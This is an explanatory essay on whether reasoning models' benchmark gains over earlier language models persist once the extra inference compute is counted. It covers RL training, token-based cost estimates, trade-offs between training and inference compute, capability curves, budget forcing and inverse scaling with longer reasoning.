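# Do reasoning models' gains stay on trend once inference compute is counted?

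## Reasoning models and the compute they spend on each answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to write a long chain of working before it gives a final answer. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic followed within about half a year. These models scored far above earlier language models on tests of mathematics, science and programming, but they also used more computation per question because they wrote much more text. A chart of scores against release dates shows the rise in scores but not the rise in computation. Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent jump remains after accounting for the extra computation.

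### Tokens, training compute and inference compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, describe the procedure. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token; the system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about a thousand runs. In each run nearly every parameter (the numbers that training adjusts) enters into roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives a rule of thumb for the cost of an answer:

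operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens written

By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens, and twenty times as many to write 20,000. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) likewise treat a model's running cost as roughly proportional to its size. The rule is approximate. Many recent models use only part of their network for each token, so the size of that part is the number to use. Very long answers also take somewhat more computation than the rule implies, because the model has to relate each new token to a growing amount of earlier text.

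Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses to produce an answer. Training compute is the computation a developer uses once, to build the model. In an introductory essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides training into pre-training on a huge and varied body of text, which supplies broad knowledge, and post-training, which makes the model useful to people. Until 2024, most discussion of "scaling" AI was about these two stages, especially pre-training.

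A developer can spread the cost of training over every later use of a model, so each question put to a popular model carries a small share of it. Inference compute, however, is needed again for every question. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that a company cannot make up this cost through volume, because if each answer takes ten times the compute, a million answers also take ten times as much.

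### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

Users could always ask an ordinary model to work step by step, and this often helped. But according to Epoch AI's essay, models with modest post-training, such as the original GPT-4, ran into sharply diminishing returns when users asked them to think longer. This changed with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

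OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Its researchers gave a pre-trained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and instructed it to write its reasoning before its answer. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem. A simple program then marked them by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. It rewarded only correct answers and the prescribed layout, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

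Each attempt's score was then its reward minus the average reward of the group of sixteen, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four attempts are right, and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so, within limits on how much one step can change the model. If all sixteen attempts are right, or all are wrong, their correctness rewards are identical and provide no training signal, so the useful problems are those that the model solves some of the time.

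DeepSeek's researchers repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, about five million attempts in all. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model had begun to check its work, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, all of which use tokens.

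One detail of the run bears directly on the dispute. At step 8,200 the researchers raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the accuracy and the length of the answers jumped. So even within a single training run, with the method held fixed, part of the improvement came with permission to write more. (The model from this run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek put the released model, R1, through further stages of training to cure that.)

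This training was cheap at first. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, also of Epoch AI, judge that the early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so a large increase in training compute does not explain the jump in scores.

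A non-reasoning model lacks this training and answers directly or after a short chain of working. Thinking tokens are the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The developer may hide them, as OpenAI did with o1 by showing users only a summary. The boundary between the two classes is not sharp. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its "extended thinking" switched off, and Ho and Berg found that even then it wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

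### GPT-4o and o1 compared

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, compares it with GPT-4o, the company's leading non-reasoning model at the time. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME (the appendix gives 9.3%), and o1 solved 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%. These figures are for a single answer to each question, but OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting and did not report how many tokens either model used.

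The testing company Artificial Analysis ran o1 and GPT-4o through seven benchmarks. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that o1 wrote 44 million tokens in all, eight times as many as GPT-4o's roughly 5.5 million. Running o1 cost about 25 times as much, at $2,767 against $109, because OpenAI also charged more for each of its tokens. Which ratio better reflects the difference in computation depends on the size of o1, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If o1 is about as large as GPT-4o, which Ho and Berg consider its likely predecessor, then the computation ratio is closer to eight and the rest of the cost difference is due to pricing.

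The gap is smaller on easier questions. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) gives token counts for a 19-question Dutch school-leaving exam in mathematics, on which GPT-4o already earned 66 of the 76 points. o1-preview used 53,971 tokens to GPT-4o's 16,071, a little over three times as many. About three quarters of o1-preview's tokens were hidden reasoning, and its visible answers were slightly shorter than GPT-4o's. The AIME is much harder than the Dutch exam, and OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting, so the token ratio behind the 74% was probably well above three and may have been above eight.

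For some pairs of models, the factor does reach the tens. Ord finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, used chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Length also varies among reasoning models. On the 200 questions of *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark since updated with models from 2026, GPT-5.4 at its medium setting averaged 3,177 tokens per answer, while another model of nearly the same accuracy averaged 83,585.

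Differences in compute per answer mattered little in older charts of progress, because evaluators usually gave each model one attempt at each question and the models all answered fairly briefly. A higher score mostly meant that a model could do more with a short answer. Once reasoning models joined the same charts, the points no longer represented comparable amounts of computation. For example, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on eight kinds of problem. It allowed GPT-4o and the other conventional models at most 4,096 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 65,536. The higher limit is reasonable, since a reasoning model cut off at 4,096 tokens would often fail to reach an answer, but the resulting scores compare two different amounts of computation as well as two kinds of model.

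### What hangs on the answer

People who forecast AI or worry about its dangers have long argued over whether capabilities grow along steady trends or sometimes leap ahead of them. If growth is steady, past trends are a fair guide to the next few years, and developers can test safeguards on systems only slightly weaker than the next ones. A leap may produce a system that nobody has prepared for.

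Some measures of AI capabilities suggest a jump when reasoning models arrived. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three of them, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, two separate straight lines fitted best, with a one-off jump at the arrival of reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. On the fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. None of these curves holds inference compute constant, and the report notes that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and greater inference compute all came in over the same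 few months, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects.

Separating the possible causes matters because they have different consequences. If o1 beat GPT-4o only because it used more compute on each question, then progress at a given level of compute per answer stayed on its earlier trend. Further gains of this sort are fairly easy to predict, since accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount each time the number of tokens doubles, but the compute they require grows quickly for the same reason. If o1 would have won by the same margin with no more tokens than GPT-4o, then a new training method produced, in one release and with little extra training compute, an improvement that nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend.

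The actual case is harder to classify than either of these, because extra tokens do little for a model that hasn't been trained to use them. When Epoch AI had GPT-4o generate far more text on GPQA questions, the model's accuracy stayed well below that of o1-preview, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's o1 probably does more than just elaborate step-by-step prompting*. It may be that longer answers account for most of the gain but became worth generating only once the new training method arrived. Whether to credit the gain to the method or to the extra compute then depends partly on what "equal compute" should mean.

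Three answers dominate the discussion. Ord argues that most of the gain comes from longer answers, which require extra compute for every question. Ho and Berg, using much of the same data, find a very large algorithmic advance, which they estimate is worth about as much on some benchmarks as a tenfold increase in training compute. They acknowledge that longer answers account for part of it. Gundlach and colleagues find both better methods and higher spending. The cost of running the most capable models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the price of reaching any given score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

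## What it would mean for the gains to be on trend

Ord, Ho and Berg, and Gundlach and colleagues reach different answers partly because they hold different things constant. A model that uses far more compute on each answer than its predecessors can be on one trend and far from another, so "on trend" needs a definition before data can be used to test it. Research from before the first reasoning models gives a rough idea of how much the extra inference compute should improve performance.

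### Score as a function of spending

Let s(x) be the score a model reaches when it spends x on each question, where x may be a number of tokens, dollars or operations. The graph of this function is the model's capability curve. Over part of its range the curve is often close to log-linear:

s(x) = a + b log₁₀ x

Every tenfold increase in spending then adds b points, until the curve flattens. A published benchmark score is one point on that curve. *More compute, more capability* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that if the curve is still rising where the evaluators stopped, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

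The curve also depends on how the evaluator lets the model use compute. One long attempt may do better or worse than ten short ones that use the same total compute, and a model told it has 100,000 tokens may work differently from one told it will be cut off at 1,000. Some questions also need more compute than others. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of using 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple one. Developers cannot target pre-training in this way, because a larger model uses more compute on every question.

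### Three tests of a trend

In a fixed-compute test, the evaluator picks a level of inference compute and checks whether the new model's score at that level continues the trend in earlier models' scores. In a fixed-score test, the evaluator picks a score and compares how much inference compute each model needs to reach it. In a joint test, the evaluator uses earlier models' results to fit the score as a function s(T, x) of training compute T and inference compute x, then checks whether the function predicts the new model's score.

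These tests can give different results for the same model. In the invented example below, Models A and B set the trend. Model C was released a year after B and was trained with no more compute than B.

| Model | Training compute (A = 1) | Score at 1¢ a question | At 10¢ | At $1 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (year 1) | 1 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| B (year 2) | 10 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
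| C (year 3) | 10 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

At $1 a question, Models A, B and C score 40%, 50% and 60%, so Model C is on trend in a fixed-spending test. It is below trend in a fixed-score test at 40%, because Model A needed $1 a question to reach that score and Model B needed 10¢, so the trend predicts 1¢ for Model C, which also needs 10¢. It is above trend in a joint test at $1. Model B had ten times Model A's training compute and scored 10 points more, but Model C has no more training compute than Model B, so its predicted score is 50% and its actual score is 60%. On a chart of each model's best score by release date, the scores are 50%, 50% and 80%, which looks like a leap.

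Whether a model is on trend depends as much on the level of spending as on the choice of test. At 1¢, Model C is 20 points below the fixed-spending trend, and at $10 it is 30 points above it.

The joint test comes closest to answering whether reasoning training added something that neither kind of compute explains, but it also needs the most data. Comparing only two models cannot establish whether Model B's extra points came from more training compute or from a year of better methods. The same problem arises with real models, because developers have usually increased compute and improved methods at the same time.

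### How a capability curve can change

Model B's curve is Model A's curve moved to the left. Model B reaches each of Model A's scores for a tenth of the money, which is a pure gain in efficiency. In general, if a new model needs 1/c of the old spending at every score, then c alone describes the change, and s_new(x) = s_old(cx). On a log-linear curve, this adds b log₁₀ c points at every level of spending.

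Model C gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in spending, while the others gain 10, so no single number describes its efficiency relative to theirs. It needs about 3¢ to reach 30%, which Model B reaches for 1¢, so at that score it is about a third as efficient as Model B. But it needs only about 32¢ to reach 50%, which costs $1 on Model B, so at that score it is about three times as efficient.

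It also has greater reach, since Models A and B never pass 50% at any price. At a score of 80%, there is no old cost to compare with the new one, so a fixed-score test cannot measure the change. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives a related warning about training. A method that reaches a given quality twice as fast as another may be slower to reach a slightly higher quality, or may never reach it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured real curves and found that newer models had gained mainly in reach and in how reliably they solve tasks within it, and less in efficiency.

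A single invention can look like many if it makes performance rise more steeply with compute. Developers adopt it once, and its measured benefit keeps growing as they increase their budgets, without any further discovery. Epoch AI's newsletter on AI progress discusses an example from training, in which experimenters compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was worth a 6.3-fold increase in compute at 10¹⁵ operations of training and a 26-fold increase at 3 × 10¹⁶. A naive extrapolation to 10²³ operations gives more than 20,000-fold, although that stretches the results across some five orders of magnitude. Reasoning training may have a similar effect with inference compute. If so, its measured benefit depends on how many tokens researchers let the models write.

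### What inference compute is worth in training compute

A joint test needs some idea of how training compute and inference compute substitute for each other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides an early measurement. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players place pieces on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The networks learned by AlphaZero, in which a program plays against itself and runs a tree search before each move. Each position in the search tree, or node, takes one run of the network, so an evaluator can change inference compute by changing the size of the tree.

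Jones trained the networks with trees of 64 nodes, then tested saved versions on a 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less inference compute to play equally well, until its tree was down to a single node. Jones was surprised that inference could replace training so easily, since it uses far less compute in absolute terms. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

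Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), and found that the rate varied with the standard of play. Among weak players, one order of training was worth a little over 1.6 orders of inference. Near perfect play the relation almost reversed, and it took 1.6 orders of training to replace 1.1 of inference. They also examined data on other techniques, including drawing many answers from a model and selecting among them, and arrived at these rules of thumb:

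| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 1–2 orders of magnitude | About 1 order |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable steps | 2–3 orders | About 2 orders |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap, such as code with tests | 5–6 orders | 3–4 orders |

Ord turns the general estimate round: ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

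The estimates, made about a year before o1, already implied that inference could bring large gains. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that extra inference could, for some tasks, match a model with 100 times the training compute, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. However, they could not fit a curve for chain of thought, the technique closest to what reasoning models do. They found little data on it, and people mostly either used it or did not, rather than varying the amount.

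The general rate is still a useful benchmark for o1. The eightfold increase in tokens from GPT-4o to o1 is 0.9 orders of magnitude. If the two models are about the same size, that should have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 2.8 to 8. Ho and Berg estimate the whole gain at about tenfold on some benchmarks, so most of it could be what this older rate predicts for answers of that length. But GPT-4o could not get this return just by writing more. Reasoning training may have given language models, within a single chain of thought, a rate of return that search and sampling had already achieved.

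Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, has since checked the rate on newer models. He grouped models by estimated training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and found how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with around 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the published token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25.

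Either figure falls within the range of one to two orders of magnitude, but the check is loose. Each group spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 orders, and the training figures for closed models are themselves estimates. If the totals cover one pass through the 198 questions, they come to about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question, so one group probably contains mostly non-reasoning models and the other reasoning models. The comparison would then mix a difference in training method with the difference in compute.

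### The number of answers matters

The exchange rate relates ratios of training and inference compute, but the absolute amounts are very different. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and takes 3 × 10¹¹ to produce a token, by Villalobos and Atkinson's figures. Suppose that Jones's rate held for GPT-3 and that an answer has 1,000 tokens. A version with a tenth of the training compute would save 2.7 × 10²³ operations in training but need an extra 4.2 × 10¹⁵ for each answer, which would use up the saving after about 64 million answers. The model would produce that many in around five hours at 300 million queries a day, a volume Villalobos and Atkinson use as an illustration.

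Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, built this into an experiment on mathematics problems. They compared a small model, with extra inference compute, against a model with about 14 times as many parameters that gave one direct answer. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of training text, three times the figure for each token written. If the larger model has M times the parameters and both train on the same text, then total compute is equal when the small model multiplies its inference by

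M + 3(M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number in its training text. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times as much inference compute. With R = 22, it can use only about 16 times as much.

The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions, and when R was low, while the larger model usually did better on the hardest questions, or when R was high. The design somewhat favours the small model, because the larger one was given no extra inference compute. Even so, the comparison shows that testing the same two models on total training and inference compute can give different results, depending on how many answers the training compute is spread over.

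### Where substitution stops

Consider a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, inference compute on the vertical axis, and a line through all the combinations that give the same score. In practice the line is shaped like an L, whereas it would slope steadily from one axis to the other if the two were freely interchangeable. Useful substitution happens around the bend. Along the upright arm, training compute is so low that even a huge increase in inference barely makes up for a little less training. Along the flat arm, inference is already near its minimum, and more training hardly reduces it further.

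A formula from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, shows where the arms come from. It extends the "Chinchilla" law of 2022, which predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N and training tokens D, by adding a term for the number of attempts k at each question:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is a measure of error based on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and the remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to 106 small models. As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the terms in N and D stay fixed after training. If those terms are too large for the target score, no number of attempts will reach it. Also, k cannot fall below one, so a model always needs enough inference compute for at least one attempt.

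Roberts and colleagues used the formula to find the best model for a given pair of training and inference budgets. A smaller model can make more attempts on the same inference budget, and the best model was much smaller and trained on far more text than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give. All their models had under a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the numbers may not apply to large reasoning models. But if counting inference also favors smaller models trained on more text at that scale, a trend line from models built to give one short answer is a poor baseline for models built to reason at length.

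Language models also show the trade-off within a single training run. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at successive points in pre-training on school mathematics problems with a mistake planted in the working. Later versions needed less inference compute to get a set number of problems right. On current models, Ruiloba Portilla finds rough L-shapes across several benchmarks.

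How far the bend extends depends on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected most single techniques to span about one order of magnitude and combinations to span two or three. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* also says the limit is often a few orders of magnitude. Tasks whose answers can be checked reliably and with little compute may be an exception, because a system can keep trying until an answer passes. In Villalobos and Atkinson's fit for programming problems, six orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace four orders of magnitude of training compute, but they had extrapolated over twice the range of their data, and on a set of mathematics problems the gains ran out.

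*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified system that generates many candidate answers and uses a scoring function to choose among them. In this system, extra inference beats extra training when the scoring function is good and the task is easy, but the advantage fades as the task gets harder. This theoretical result agrees with Snell and colleagues' result on hard questions. A large gain from o1 on problems GPT-4o could almost never solve would therefore be harder to attribute to inference compute alone than an equal gain on problems GPT-4o solved some of the time.

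### Tokens, dollars, operations and time

The unit used for x can change the result of any of these comparisons. Tokens are easy to count but don't account for model size, which affects the GPQA comparison. Under the Chinchilla law, the best model size grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so models with a tenth of the training compute would be about a third of the size. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.6 times as many operations, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson counted operations, so the apparent agreement between their rate and Ruiloba Portilla's partly reflects a difference in units.

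Prices reflect model size, but they also include the seller's profit margin and the price of hardware, which may be why the gap between o1 and GPT-4o is so much wider in dollars than in tokens. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the models. Gundlach and colleagues try to remove these by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and by dividing out the decline in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold each year, to better algorithms. When a test fixes spending in dollars, a newer model therefore gets credit for cheaper chips and thinner margins as well as better algorithms.

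Operations are the natural unit for measuring whether a method does more with the same computation, but developers of closed models rarely publish the figures needed to calculate them. Total parameter counts can mislead. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many for each token. Dehghani and colleagues also show that a design that needs far fewer operations may not run much faster, because moving data in and out of memory takes time.

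Users notice how long a response takes, but that time depends on the hardware and on how much of the work can run in parallel. A hundred parallel attempts may take little longer than one while using a hundred times the computation. The choice of unit matters less within a single model, because doubling the tokens in one chain of thought roughly doubles the operations, the price and the time.

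## How accuracy rises with the number of thinking tokens

The most direct way to measure the effect of extra inference compute is to vary only the number of thinking tokens a single model uses. The model's parameters stay the same, so a better training method can't explain any change in its score. OpenAI published the first well-known curve of accuracy against inference compute with o1, and several developers have since released similar results.

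### The o1 chart

In September 2024 OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME problems against test-time compute, using a logarithmic axis for compute. Accuracy on single answers rises from about 20% to about 80% as compute increases roughly a hundredfold. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so the hundredfold is an estimate, and nobody outside the company can tell how many tokens each point represents.

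The dots lie close to a straight line, so the log-linear formula, score = a + b log₁₀(x), describes them well. A gain of 60 points over two factors of ten makes b equal to 30. To gain ten more points, the model has to multiply its compute by 10^(10/b), which here is the cube root of ten, or about 2.15. Suppose for illustration that o1 scored 20% with 1,000 tokens per problem, which makes a equal to −70. The rest of the line then follows:

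| Score | Tokens per problem | Extra tokens for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | |
| 30% | 2,150 | 1,150 |
| 40% | 4,640 | 2,490 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5,360 |
| 60% | 21,500 | 11,500 |
| 70% | 46,400 | 24,900 |
| 80% | 100,000 | 53,600 |

The step from 70% to 80% adds more tokens than the five earlier steps combined. The compute needed depends heavily on the slope, b. Each ten-point gain would multiply compute by about 3.2 if b were 20, and by ten if b were 10.

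### Ways of changing how long a model thinks

OpenAI did not explain how it varied the length of o1's thinking, and different methods can give different curves. The best-known open experiment used s1, a model that Muennighoff and colleagues released in January 2025. They trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions, each with a chain of reasoning from one of Google's reasoning models. They then controlled how long the model thought with a method they called budget forcing. If the model reached a set limit, their program ended the thinking and made it answer. If the model was about to finish early, the program added "Wait", and the model carried on. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions rose with thinking time, much as it had for o1.

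Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two halves of this method, cutting the thinking short and adding "Wait", separately on the 2024 AIME and found that nearly all of the rise came from cutting the thinking short. Two Qwen2.5 models with no training on long chains of reasoning produced the same kind of rising curve when Wu cut them off at limits between 256 and 1,024 tokens. Adding "Wait" had much less effect. Two additions raised one Qwen model from 15.6% to 18.9% but left a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at 77.8%, with almost all its answers unchanged. The score of s1 began to fluctuate after the fourth "Wait", as the model switched between answers to the same problem.

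A curve made by cutting a model off early can't rise above the model's normal score. It shows how much accuracy the model loses when it can't finish, not that it would score higher than normal with more time. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write longer answers during reinforcement learning and reached scores it could not reach before.

Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can set a limit on its thinking tokens. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on mathematics questions rises logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens allowed. The model usually uses fewer tokens than the limit allows.

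OpenAI trained its two open models of August 2025 to work at three levels of effort, which a user selects by writing, for example, "Reasoning: low" in the instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports log-linear returns on most tasks. These are the larger model's scores without tools, including those on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions from many fields:

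| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |

Running a model at different thinking levels tests the returns to thinking better than cutting its thinking short, because the model has learned to finish its work at each level. However, each curve has only three points, and the levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of compute.

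### Why the line has to bend

The straight line in the o1 example gives a negative score below about 215 tokens and a score above 100% beyond about 464,000. Real scores stay between 0% and 100%, so the curve has to flatten at both ends, forming an S shape. On multiple-choice tests, the lower end is the score from guessing. The upper end may be well below 100% if there are questions the model can't answer with any number of tokens.

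One possible explanation for the curve's shape is that each problem needs a minimum number of tokens. The score at a given budget is then the share of problems whose minimum falls within it, and the slope depends on how many more problems become solvable as the budget grows. Usually a few problems need almost no thinking, a few need a great deal, and most fall in between, so the curve is steepest in the middle. Wu gives the same explanation for the curves from cut-off models.

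On a simple S-curve, each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) by a fixed amount. Suppose the odds quadruple each time. A model that starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, goes to 50% and then to 80%, as on the straight line. Another tenfold increase takes it only to 94%, and the next to 98.5%. Between 20% and 80%, the curve stays within two percentage points of the straight line, so a handful of noisy measurements in that range would not be enough to distinguish them.

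The gpt-oss scores fit this pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the model scores near the bottom of the scale, the second step up in effort adds more than the first (6.3 points versus 3.4). On the AIME, where it scores near the top, the second step adds much less than the first (12.5 versus 29.6). On GPQA Diamond, the two steps add about the same amount. The comparison is rough because each step may multiply the tokens by a different factor on each test.

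An average can also hide large differences between questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems that involved finding the best explanation for some evidence. High effort raised overall accuracy only from 82.5% to 86.3%. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the problems that people found hardest, while the easiest third showed no such gain. A test with many easy questions will therefore make thinking look less valuable than a harder test of the same skill would.

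The slope also varies with the model. Ruiloba Portilla plotted scores for the two gpt-oss models against the tokens they used. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. So no single value of b describes how much accuracy rises with thinking tokens, even for two models that one company trained by similar methods and released on the same day.

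### The comparison with brute force

The o1 chart plots compute on a logarithmic axis, so its straight line means that compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise steadily. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord notes that such exponential growth is typical of brute force, where a system repeats a basic approach until something works. He therefore disputes the view, often drawn from the chart, that OpenAI had found an unusually good way to use compute.

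Ord compares o1 with an experiment called *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and took the best solution. The resulting accuracy curves also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%, and bend into an S over a wider range. One would expect this shape if problems differ greatly in difficulty, since a problem that a model solves once in ten attempts needs around ten attempts, and one that it solves once in a thousand needs around a thousand. Many methods, good and bad, will produce a similar line when problem difficulty spans several orders of magnitude.

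Ord argues that the published chart gives little evidence about whether o1 does better than brute force, but guesses that it does. The o1 experiment also used a stricter standard. Repeated-sampling curves usually count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful in practice only when something can pick out the right attempt. The o1 chart counts only the model's single answer, so even if the two lines had the same slope, o1 would be doing something that repeated sampling alone does not.

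Plotting both methods on the same numbered axis, over the same range of compute, would give better evidence. If the reasoning model scores higher at equal compute, it uses that amount more effectively. If its line is also steeper, its advantage grows as compute increases. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher plateau more impressive than a shift to the left, which only divides the compute needed by a constant. For example, if accuracy rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes 100 times the compute. If it rises 60 points, the same gain takes ten times. Ord's precedent is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice and can halve the exponent in the amount of computation needed to search ahead.

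Ord would also like developers to plot human performance on these charts and to test old and new models at overlapping budgets. In OpenAI's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the budgets for o3 did not overlap with those for o1.

### Where longer thinking stops helping

Measured accuracy sometimes falls as reasoning gets longer, unlike the S-curve, which flattens at the top but never turns down. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, accuracy fell to about 80%.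 The model's reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant details, as if it had to use everything in the prompt.

On another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

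The largest fall, DeepSeek-R1's drop from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractions, is harder to interpret because it appeared only when Gema and colleagues did not set the length of the model's reasoning. They took five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The longer answers were less accurate, but a model may write more because it is already confused, so the length need not have caused the errors. The fall did not appear when the researchers asked R1 for different amounts of reasoning. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence because its accuracy fell under both procedures.

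OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the counting task with mathematical distractions, and it improved on the version with Python distractions when the researchers requested more reasoning. None of the models declined much on standard arithmetic tests. Inverse scaling therefore occurs, but it depends on the task and the model, and the researchers deliberately looked for tasks that would cause it.

The evidence for a downturn on more ordinary tests varies in quality, and *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides only weak evidence that long thinking does net harm. The paper used budget forcing to test a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems, and reports accuracy of 37.8% at 2,000 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. Accuracy clearly levels off, but the final drop equals only about half a problem. The paper's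 count of answers that changed from right to wrong also contains an error. The count is supposed to cover all changes from a given budget onward, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises, but it grows from 31 to 83.

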